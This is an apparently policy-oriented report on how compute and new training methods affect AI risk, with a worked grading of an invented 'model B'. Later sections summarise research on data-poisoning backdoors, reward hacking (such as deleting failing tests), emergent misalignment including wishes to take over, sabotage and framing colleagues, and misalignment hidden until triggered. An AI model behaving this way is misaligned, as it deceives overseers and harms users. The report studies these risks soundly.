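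The next models may test the relationship between loss and capability. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

### Whether Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of trend in hacking

A general index can also hide a jump in one dangerous area. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a leap in the hacking ability of its model Claude Mythos Preview, and gave access only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. To test the claim against public evidence, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen sets of hacking tasks into a single index and drew a straight line through the scores of models released since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about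 seven months ahead of that line (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Most of the tasks in the index measured how well a model could exploit a weakness that testers had already described to it. Evidence on finding new weaknesses was harder to interpret. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so some of the increase may have come from people searching harder. In curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model was better than the tools the project already used.

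Britain's AI Security Institute reached a similar view from its own tests. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes an improvement over earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many stages, at a time when performance was already rising quickly.

It is less clear whether scale caused the jump. Anthropic charged about five times as much for Mythos Preview as for its previous best model, which suggests a larger model, but by McCandlish's account most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* argues that the model fits the trend once its size and the time since earlier models are taken into account, and that the real change was that developers could increase size again. Epoch AI's trend cannot confirm this because it tracks progress by date, and a model seven months ahead of that trend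 could still be as capable as its compute would lead one to expect.

For a regulator, the lost preparation time matters more than its cause. If software companies had planned their defences around the trend, they would have had three to thirteen months less to prepare than they expected.

### Whether scale changes behaviour

A more capable model may also behave differently, sometimes for the worse. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions for *TruthfulQA* on subjects where many people hold false beliefs. Larger models often answered less truthfully. In one family, a model with 6 billion parameters was 17% less truthful than one about a sixtieth its size, probably because it was better at reproducing common misconceptions from its training data.

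*Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, with 11 winners from 99 entries. One winning task told the model to end a famous saying with a different word from the usual one. Larger models were more likely to write the familiar ending because they had memorised the saying better, and this overrode the instruction. In other winning tasks, models copied bad patterns from their training data, answered an easier question instead of the real one, or were misled by correct examples.

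Several of these trends later reversed. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, tried the tasks on a version of PaLM with 540 billion parameters, trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Larger models still did worse on only four of the 11 tasks. On six others, performance fell as models grew but rose again in the largest model. Trends in the behaviour of smaller models, in either direction, are therefore a poor basis for predicting how a larger model will behave.

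The effect of size can also differ between model families. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) gave Anthropic's models short biographies of imaginary users and asked for the models' opinions. Larger models more often repeated the view that the user was likely to hold. At 52 billion parameters, they did so in over 90% of their answers to questions about philosophy and about natural language processing research. The blog post *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic, at any size* (nostalgebraist, 2023) repeated the test on OpenAI's base models and found no such trend, which suggests that size alone does not cause this behavior.

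### Larger datasets and poisoned documents

More data brings a separate risk, because nobody can read trillions of tokens to check them. An attacker can poison a dataset by publishing documents that teach a model to misbehave whenever a secret phrase appears in its input. Many researchers assumed that the attacker would need to control a certain share of the data. If so, larger datasets would be harder to poison, because the attacker would have to publish more documents.

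For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The amount of training text was proportional to model size, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each dataset in which a trigger phrase came just before a run of gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase when the dataset contained 250 of these documents, but 100 were not enough for the attack to work reliably. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

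If the result held at the size of model B, the same documents would make up about one token in 60 million of its training data. The attack would be no harder than on a small model, and a developer that collected more of the web would give the attacker more places to plant the documents. However, the experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters, and the planted behaviour was producing gibberish, which is simple to teach and easy to notice. Smaller fine-tuning experiments found a similar pattern when the hidden behaviour was complying with harmful requests. It is still unclear whether a few hundred documents could teach a frontier model something as complicated as writing insecure code on command, or whether the planted behaviour would survive post-training.

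For an assessor comparing models A and B, the origin of the data matters more than the extra 5 trillion tokens. Doubling a dataset with text from trusted publishers could add little risk of poisoning, far less than adding a small amount of text from websites that anyone can edit.

### Forecasting model B from its compute

Forecasts of benchmark performance are much less accurate for individual tasks than for averages across many tasks. Owen (2024), in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, fitted trends to models from 11 families and used them to predict the performance of models with ten times as much compute. The average error was 6 percentage points for average scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks from BIG-Bench. It was 18 points for individual tasks, which was still much better than chance.

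In a hypothetical example, model A completes 40% of a set of hacking tasks, and the trend among earlier models points to 50% for its successor, model B. An error of 18 points in either direction would put B at 32% or 68%, so B could be slightly worse at hacking than A or far better. No one could tell which from B's training compute alone.

Model B's compute is only 2.5 times model A's, so the forecast errors might be smaller than Owen's. But two fifths of B's compute went to reinforcement learning, which was barely used in the models Owen studied. Similarly, Kaplan (2026) says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not reflect reinforcement learning. B's developer could improve the forecast by training a series of small models with B's method, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, and scoring them on the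 hacking tasks with partial credit.

Researchers have found no stable curve relating compute to flattery, or to the chance that a model has learned a hidden trigger, so they have no error figure for predictions of these behaviours. A developer has to ask models A and B the same questions to find out whether B flatters its users more.

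## Judging whether a training method is new

No law or technical standard specifies how different a training method must be to count as new. Assessors who disagree about a training run can refer to the same compute figure, but for a method they have only a description, which the developer usually writes. General standards for managing AI risk offer little help because most of them, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, address systems built for one kind of task and largely predate general-purpose models.

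### What "new" can mean

A training method may be new to the whole field, to the company that uses it, or to the person who evaluates the result. If it is new to the field, someone has to do the basic research. A company that adopts a method its rivals have used for two years can read their papers and hire their staff, but its own engineers have not yet seen such a run go wrong. An evaluator may have tested dozens of reasoning models but never one trained on scores from another model. The developer can solve much of that problem by explaining how it trained the model.

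European railway law makes part of this distinction. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), the novelty of a change covers both what is innovative in the railway sector and what is new to the organisation making the change.

A training method can also be new even if each of its parts is familiar. DNV GL's *Qualification of New Technology* (2011), a guide from a Norwegian company that certifies ships and offshore equipment, warns that proven components assembled in a novel way may amount to a new technology. Developers have long used models to write training data and to score answers. But if one model both writes the practice problems and marks the answers, its misunderstanding of a subject will cause errors in both.

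Small changes can add up too. Suppose a developer tests six changes one at a time against its old method, finds each harmless, and adopts all six. It has not tested any of the 15 possible pairs together. The railway regulation deals with this by making a company consider all the safety-related changes it has made to the same part of the system since its last full risk assessment, including those it had judged too minor to matter. For an AI developer, the equivalent starting point is the last comprehensively assessed model, as in Anthropic's 2025 policy.

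### A checklist for comparing two methods

An assessor can compare a new model's training with its predecessor's by asking six questions.

| Question | What would be a substantial change |
|---|---|
| What earns the model a high score? | Different kinds of task, much longer tasks, or a score that depends on different behaviour |
| Who or what gives the score? | A move between people, checking programs and other models |
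| Where do the data come from? | A new source, such as another model's outputs or users' conversations |
| What is the architecture, and does the model reason in readable text? | A new network design, or reasoning that nobody can read |
| Does the model keep learning after release? | Parameters that continue to change in use |
| Did AI systems design the method? | A method that no member of staff can fully explain |

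A new reward creates new opportunities for reward hacking. If a coding model is scored on whether the software's tests pass, it may score as well by deleting a failing test as by fixing the fault. Longer tasks make the effect of a reward harder to predict. If a model receives only one score, after 200 steps, and that score is good, simple forms of reinforcement learning strengthen all 200 steps, including careless or dishonest ones that happened to do no harm that time.

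The scorer can be a person, a program or another model. People tire and can be flattered. A program repeats its mistakes, but an engineer can find them by reading the code. A scoring model's standards are hard to inspect because they are encoded in its parameters, and it may miss the same errors as the model it scores. If 20% of a model's answers are wrong and the scorer overlooks one in ten of those errors, it will reward wrong answers in 2% of all cases. If it overlooks half of them, perhaps because the two models learned from similar data, the figure is 10%.

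A model trained on another model's outputs can pick up its faults along with its skills. A new source of training data may also contain the questions that evaluators use, so a high score may reflect memory. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from an industry body of leading developers, recommends checking for this overlap before comparing two models' results.

**Readable reasoning.** Evaluators read a reasoning model's chain of thought for signs of deception or cheating. For its own tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten working days of access with the model's reasoning visible. A developer could let a model carry internal numbers from one step to the next without turning them into words. Written reasoning can leave things out, but there is no comparable way to read the numbers, so evaluators would lose evidence they rely on.

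**Learning after release.** Test results describe a model's parameters on the day of the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that auditors list the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when one of those assumptions stops holding. Findings about a model that learns continually could therefore expire within days.

**AI-designed methods.** When an engineer designs a change to training, someone can explain why it should work and which alternatives failed. An AI system might instead try a thousand variants and keep the one with the best test score. People may then not know why that variant works, and its score may overstate how good it is. If all thousand variants are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the winner will look about 3.2 points better than it is.

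Developers had not reached full automation by late 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports an eleven-week study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though researchers reported "signs of life". AI had already changed how people choose methods. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that a researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Methods may therefore change faster than outside evaluators can learn about them, even with people in charge.

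The six answers should not get equal weight. The reward and the scorer directly shape a model's behaviour, so a change in either is a reason to doubt that the new model will behave like its predecessor. Unreadable reasoning and continued learning mostly make the model harder to observe, which makes every other change harder to assess.

### How other industries grade novelty

Railways, aviation and offshore engineering have judged new designs for decades, and none of them treats novelty as a single measurable quantity.

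Under the European regulation, a railway company first asks whether a planned change affects safety at all. If it does, the company uses expert judgement to decide whether the change is significant, considering six things:

- the credible worst case if the system fails, allowing for safety barriers outside it
- novelty
- complexity
- whether anyone can monitor the change throughout the system's life and intervene
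- whether the company can go back to the old system
- earlier changes that the company judged insignificant

The regulation sets no weights or threshold for deciding whether a change is significant. If the company decides it is not, it only has to document its reasons. Otherwise it must carry out a full risk assessment, and an independent body examines the result. To show that the risk is acceptable, the company can follow a recognised code of practice, compare the new system with one already proven in use, or estimate the risk directly. The European Commission notes that companies often use direct estimation for complex or innovative changes. This is to be expected, because a truly new system has no code of practice and no similar system to compare it with.

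American aviation regulators judge whether a design is new by comparing it with existing rules. Under section 21.16 of the federal rules (FAA, 2014), the regulator writes special conditions when existing standards are inadequate because an aircraft has a "novel or unusual design feature". The FAA did this for a network in Textron's Model 700 that let wireless devices and internet connections reach electronics that earlier aircraft had kept isolated. Wireless networks were common on the ground, but the standards for large aircraft did not cover this use. The FAA also listed side-stick controllers among the Airbus A380's novel features, although Airbus had used them on its A320 since the 1980s. By this definition, a feature stays novel until the rules are updated, even if pilots are already familiar with it.

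A design can be novel in this sense without being dangerous. The FAA's *Special Conditions* for the Boeing 787-8 covered a system that fills the space in the fuel tanks with nitrogen, making the tanks much less flammable than the rules required. Britain's equivalent rule, the CAA's *21.B.75 Special conditions*, lets the regulator act for any of three separate reasons: the design is novel, its intended use is unconventional, or experience with similar products has revealed a hazard.

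DNV's method comes closest to a grade. It places each part of a system on a grid, according to how well engineers know the technology and how well they know the conditions in which it will work:

| | Proven technology | Limited field history | New or unproven technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known application | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Limited knowledge of the application | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| New application | 3 | 4 | 4 |

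The classes range from 1, which involves no new technical uncertainty, to 4, which involves demanding new challenges. CCS Norway's *Developing Longship*, which draws lessons from a Norwegian carbon capture and storage project, explains that every technology outside class 1 needs qualification, a structured programme of analysis and testing. DNV (2019) says the aim is to ensure that engineers have identified the relevant ways a technology can fail and gathered evidence on each.

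DNV GL's *DNVGL CG 0197* (2019) applies this procedure to additive manufacturing (3D printing). This is a useful parallel for AI training because the novelty is in how the manufacturer makes the part. A printed bracket may have the same shape as a forged one but contain tiny pores that make it crack sooner.

Experience with technology qualification has not led to uniform practice. *DNV GL Calls for Technology Qualification Standards* (Marine Technology News, 2016) reported DNV GL's complaint that methods for qualifying subsea equipment varied so much that firms could not easily build on one another's work.

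### What carries over to AI

The FAA's test for novelty also works well for training methods. A method is novel if the people who designed the existing evaluations did not have such a method in mind. This is easier to establish than whether the method is original, and it shows which evaluations need fixing. For example, an evaluation that looks for deception in written reasoning is inadequate for a model that does not reason in writing, even if many companies have released such models.

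Other parts of these systems rely on assumptions that don't hold for AI. The FAA can write special conditions for one feature because the ordinary rules still cover the wings and the engines. Training on a new reward adjusts parameters throughout a model, so it can alter behaviour on tasks that were not part of the training. An assessor who lists the changes one by one therefore cannot assume that each affects only its own area.

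DNV's grid also assumes that engineers know where a valve or pump will operate. Customers can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, so some of its applications will always be new. If assessors gave every such model a high grade for this reason, the grade would no longer distinguish one model from another. It would be more useful to assess how well the developer knows the method in its current role in training.

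A developer is also very unlikely to train a frontier model dozens of times to see how much the results vary, because each run costs as much as the first. A manufacturer qualifying a 3D printer, by contrast, can make dozens of identical parts and test them until they break. The developer can repeat the process with small models, but the results may not hold at full size.

The AI industry's nearest equivalent to the railways' comparison with a proven system focuses on models' abilities more than on training methods. A Frontier Model Forum guide describes comparisons like G42's, in which a developer infers that a new model poses acceptable risk because it scores below an earlier one. The guide makes an exception for qualitatively new abilities, such as operating a computer or reasoning at length, which may need a separate assessment even if the model scores lower on ordinary tests. The exception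 is sensible, but it covers only changes in what a model can do. A new scorer might make a model more deceptive without making it more capable, and a comparison of abilities could miss that.

### Attempts to measure similarity

A measurement taken from the finished models would avoid much of this judgement. Researchers have developed several, but none measures how similar two training methods are.

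**Internal representations.** When a model processes a text, its units take on a pattern of numeric values called activations. Two models with different numbers of units cannot be compared unit by unit, so a common technique, centred kernel alignment, compares how they group their inputs. The researcher gives both models the same texts and records, for every pair of texts, how alike the first model's activations are (K) and how alike the second model's are (L). After adjusting both sets of figures for their averages, the similarity is

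S = ΣKL / √(ΣK² × ΣL²)

where each sum runs over all pairs of texts. S is 1 if both models treat the same texts as alike to the same relative degree, and 0 if their groupings have nothing in common.

Models trained separately on similar text can score highly because they have learned about the same world. Models can also score highly despite a small but dangerous difference. If a hidden trigger affects one text in a million, a random sample of 10,000 texts has about a 1% chance of including it. Computing the score also requires access to a model's internal activations, which outside evaluators often lack.

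**Shared errors.** Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right, so their mistakes are more informative. Suppose two models each get 800 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions right. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 40. If both are wrong on 120, and choose the same wrong option on 90 of these, they probably have something in common.

Models may make the same mistakes only because they took the same test, since some questions are hard for every model and some wrong options are tempting. A researcher can allow for this by first measuring the overlap between several unrelated models, but these are scarce because leading developers train on much of the same public text. Shared errors are more useful for judging a scorer. If B and the model that scores it make the same mistakes, the scorer is likely to reward those mistakes. High similarity between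 B and its scorer is therefore a bad sign, whereas high similarity between B and its predecessor would be mildly reassuring.

Researchers can also test whether one model's parameters came from another's. Developers normally start a training run with random parameters, so two separate runs should not match position by position, while a fine-tuned copy usually stays close to its original. The order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary, which allows a statistical test. The researcher measures how closely the two models' parameters match, then shuffles the units of one model 999 times without changing what the model does, and measures the match each time. If the models are independent, the probability that the original order matches better than all 999 shuffled versions is one in 1,000.

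This test can expose a company that presents a modified copy of somebody else's model as its own, but it reveals little about the training method. If a developer fine-tuned an old model with an entirely new reward, the test would still show that the two models were closely related. B's developer trained it from scratch with more parameters than A, so the test would find no relation between them even if every step of their training had been the same. A student model trained from its own random starting weights would also appear unrelated to the teacher whose outputs it learned to imitate.

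All three measures need a baseline. To interpret a similarity of 0.8 between A and B, a researcher has to know how similar two models would be if the developer had trained both by A's method from different random starts. Measuring this directly requires a second full-sized run, so in practice researchers get the baseline from small models.

### Why similar outputs do not show similar training

Training selects a model partly by its outputs, and many different sets of parameters can produce the same outputs on any test. For example, one model might refuse to help with hacking because it learned from thousands of human-written refusals. Another might refuse because it learned to recognise the kinds of request for which a scoring model rewarded refusal. Both might refuse all 1,000 requests in an evaluation, but if a request were phrased unlike anything the scorer saw, one might refuse and the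 other might not.

As with a clean record of tests for failures, perfect agreement on 1,000 tests is compatible with thousands of disagreements over a million uses, and these may be concentrated in the situations that nobody tested. Distillation further weakens any inference from matching outputs, because it is designed to reproduce a model's outputs by different means.

Different answers also don't show that two models were trained by different methods, because two runs of the same method can produce models that answer differently if the random starting weights or the order of the data differ. An evaluator who wants to know how a model was trained therefore has to ask for the training records.

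### Secrecy and relabelling

Developers regard those records as some of their most valuable property. METR's study of Anthropic shows how much an outside evaluator can learn. According to METR's description, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic supplied measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used in each area, scores for unreleased models, forecasts and interviews with staff. METR concluded that, on tasks with clear specifications, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

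Much of the redacted material concerned methods. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the evidence that METR saw but could not describe. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. The public therefore knows that something else caused it, probably including new or better methods, but cannot tell what changed.

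Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers move faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to an Associated Press report cited by Brinsa. Anthropic's concern is serious, because publishing an effective training method would spread it to companies with weaker safeguards. The concern is weaker when the details go only to a regulator bound by confidentiality. Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors access to training processes and to how a company divides its compute. Only some of the audit team would see the most sensitive material, and only on site. The full report would go to the company's board and in some cases to regulators, and the public would receive a redacted version. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain METR's full report and endorses a proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

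Most outside evaluations involve less access than this one. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on scores Anthropic supplied for 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. An evaluator with so little access can ask whether the training method changed but has few ways to check the answer.

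A public description can also be accurate and still give the wrong impression. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said a figure above two was plausible, according to Brinsa. METR read the private version and agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. However, METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

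A developer can describe the same training method in different ways. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to each question, a second model picks the best, and the developer trains the first model to imitate the chosen answers. The developer could truthfully call this supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data. Its effect is much like reinforcement learning with a model as the scorer, because both push the first model towards answers that the second rates highly. If new methods attract extra scrutiny, a developer has a reason to choose the more familiar name. When it wants to attract investors, it has a reason to present a routine adjustment as a breakthrough.

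An assessor can avoid most of this by ignoring the name and asking what happened at each stage: what went into the model, what it produced, who or what judged the output, and how the judgement changed the parameters. Standardised answers would also make companies easier to compare. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about safety that an outsider could verify, and argues that safety standards cannot develop out of opaque judgement. The same problem limits any grade for novelty, because if only one evaluator has seen the evidence, nobody else can learn to apply the grade in the same way.

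### Grading model B

In an invented example, post-training took 10% of model A's compute and reinforcement learning took 40% of model B's, leaving out synthetic data. Including B's synthetic data lowers its share to 36%. The increase alone is mainly new in scale, because a developer could spend four times the share on the same tasks and scores. B's method is different because another model scored most of B's answers, whereas people and checking programs scored most of A's.

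DNV's grid can be used to grade each item on the checklist if the grid's rows describe how well the developer knows a method in its current role. The details below are invented, as are the models.

| Checklist item | Change from A to B (invented) | Class |
|---|---|---|
| What earns a high score | Similar goals, with many more open-ended tasks | 2 |
| Who or what gives the score | Mostly another model | 3 |
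| Source of the data | Some synthetic data, where A had none | 2 |
| Architecture and reasoning | A larger network of the same design, with readable reasoning | 1 |
| Learning after release | None, as before | 1 |
| Who designed the method | The developer's staff, as before | 1 |

The scorer is in class 3 because the field's history with the method and knowledge of this application are both limited. Only ten of the 60 earlier models in the invented record had learned mainly from another model's scores. B's developer has never used the method in so large a role, and the training of only three of those ten models used it in a role nearly as large.

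B's overall grade should be 3, the highest of its six grades. The average is only 1.7, and a developer could lower it further by listing more unchanged items. The assessor should also grade combinations of items. If the model that scored B's answers also wrote B's synthetic data, and nobody had combined those two techniques at this scale, the combination could belong in class 4.

Another careful evaluator might decide that ten earlier models are enough to make the application a known one, and put the scorer in class 2. B would still need qualification, because DNV's rule requires it for everything above class 1. Evaluators would disagree more if the developer disclosed only that B had received "expanded reinforcement learning". That could equally describe a class 1 change, in which the old scorers are used for more of the same work, or a class 3 change. An evaluator who cannot find out which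 is true should record the whole range, from 1 to 3, and the question that the developer did not answer.

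## What happened when training methods changed

Grading a method as new makes sense only if new methods tend to change what models can do or how they behave. The best evidence comes from cases where researchers changed the training and kept most other things the same.

### Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, made by applying reinforcement learning to its existing base model. The base model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the design formula, its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

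As the company explains in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model wrote 16 answers to each question in mathematics, coding or logic. A program scored each answer for reaching the correct result and for following a set format. The algorithm then compared each score with the others in its group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training made answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers were right and only correctness counted, each right answer would have an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If all 16 were wrong, they would all get the same score, so the model would learn nothing from the question.

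DeepSeek gave the model no human examples of reasoning to copy. The model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). DeepSeek's revised paper gives a final score of 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%.

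The extra training used little compute compared with pretraining. It ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each. If every answer had reached the maximum length, the model would have processed about 2.1 × 10^11 tokens. Each token takes ten operations per active parameter (two to write it, six to learn from it and two to compare the model with an earlier version of itself), which gives a total of about 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP. That is 2.4% of the pretraining compute, leaving out attention. The true share is probably lower because most answers were shorter.

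Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the EU's threshold might miss the real source of a reasoning model's abilities unless regulators read "cumulative compute" very broadly. Even a broad reading would not have put R1-Zero over the threshold, since its two training stages total only about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

Part of the gain came from longer answers. During training, the model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and its score jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length. The model therefore used far more compute on each contest problem after training than before. But the base model could not use a long answer well, and it learned to do so in training.

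The base model may also have had much of the ability already. DeepSeek concludes that such models have substantial untapped potential for reasoning, and its pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code. Some web pages in that data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so some of R1-Zero's ability may have come from accidental distillation. Either way, someone who tested the base model in the ordinary way would have recorded 15.6% and had little reason to expect 71%.

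The new method also had unintended side effects. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly lowered performance. R1-Zero was also poor at following detailed instructions, scoring 46.6% on a test where R1 later reached 83.3%.

The evidence that safety changed is weaker. DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Because GPT-4o is another company's model, this comparison does not isolate the effect of the new training. DeepSeek also warned that R1's better reasoning could make a dangerous plan more workable if someone got past the model's safeguards.

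DeepSeek used no scoring model for reasoning tasks, because it had found that models learn to exploit a scoring model's errors during large-scale reinforcement learning. For the same reason, it used preference-based scores only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning. These choices matter for model B because its invented developer relied on another model for most of the scores in a stage that took 40% of its compute.

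### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

A small amount of training can also change a model's behaviour on subjects the training did not cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. On questions unrelated to coding, the model then sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

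*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear in comparison runs where the training code was secure, or where it was insecure but the request gave an educational reason for it. The flaws alone therefore did not cause the change, and it mattered whether the answers amounted to harming an unsuspecting user. However, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open models in which the educational version also raised misalignment above the starting level.

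The size of the effect depends heavily on which questions are asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the often-quoted rate of 20% comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result and extended it by training GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. All eight sets of wrong answers caused misalignment, and matching sets of correct answers did not. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

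Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a scoring model that rewarded wrong answers, and misalignment grew as training went on. A score carries far less information than a written example, so the broader misbehaviour must have been easy for the model to learn.

Wang and colleagues found a likely mechanism by comparing GPT-4o's internal activations before and after fine-tuning. One pattern, which they named the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. A model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining. Fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice strengthens any malicious character among them, because making that character more prominent makes such answers more likely.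 The character's other behaviour then appears in unrelated conversations.

The share of bad data also mattered. In sets of 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad. The toxic persona became more active at 5%, while the misalignment score was still zero. In the earlier example of a scoring model that overlooks half of a model's errors, 10% of all cases were rewarded wrong answers. That falls between the 5% at which Wang and colleagues saw the persona become more active and the 25% at which they first saw misalignment. The comparison is loose because their examples were deliberately wrong, and they caution that misalignment could appear below 25%.

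### How widely emergent misalignment occurs

Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open models. Only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both repeated runs. Misalignment appeared late, usually after the model had mostly learned to write insecure code. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the coding skill. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long.

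That conclusion is reassuring about ordinary fine-tuning, but less so about the largest models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on insecure code lowered alignment in all four models tested: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and two Qwen models with 235 billion and 397 billion parameters. Stopping training early also requires a test that shows when the misalignment begins.

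Measurements of misalignment after fine-tuning are hard to compare. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) examined 8 models and 13 fine-tuning datasets in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They argue that the usual misalignment rates depend on the choice of questions, judge and cut-off, and do not always distinguish malice from a loss of ability. Two models with similar overall rates could misbehave in quite different ways.

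Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on each test question, recorded before any narrow fine-tuning, helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. If this works for other kinds of training, a developer could identify vulnerable areas in advance, though an outside evaluator would need access to the model's internals to do the same.

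### Misalignment after reward hacking

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, November 2025) suggested that ordinary training could cause emergent misalignment. That would make it a more serious concern than if someone had to write thousands of bad answers on purpose. The team told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents, and then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training process. Once the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in unrelated tests, for instance by sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious users.

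Three remedies helped: preventing the cheating, making safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that models encouraged to cheat were the least misaligned and models warned against it were the most misaligned, probably because cheating with permission does not teach a model to break rules. Anthropic says it already uses inoculation prompting when training Claude, as a backstop against cheating that it fails to detect.

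*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) supports part of this account. Models that never learned to cheat showed no rise in misalignment, and cheating models trained with inoculation prompts scored about the same. The researchers also tried to get the same protection by training a model on documents that described cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed this belief even under hostile questioning but gained no protection. A model's stated beliefs are therefore weak evidence of how training will affect it.

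Inoculation prompting may also leave the problem in place. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the right prompt can bring much of the suppressed behaviour back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide misalignment until some feature of the context triggers it. Standard test questions might miss misalignment hidden this way.

Outside Anthropic, the results have been mixed. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes a repeat of the experiment at Britain's AI Security Institute, using four open models and programming problems with three planted loopholes. When the prompt described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat in most runs. When the only information about the loopholes came from synthetic documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat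 but OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models did not.

Misalignment followed less consistently. The Olmo models that learned from documents had average misalignment scores of about 6% to 13%, and most of the increase came from a single test of whether the model would frame a colleague. In the worst of these runs, the model failed that test 65% of the time but the simple question-and-answer tests less than 6% of the time.

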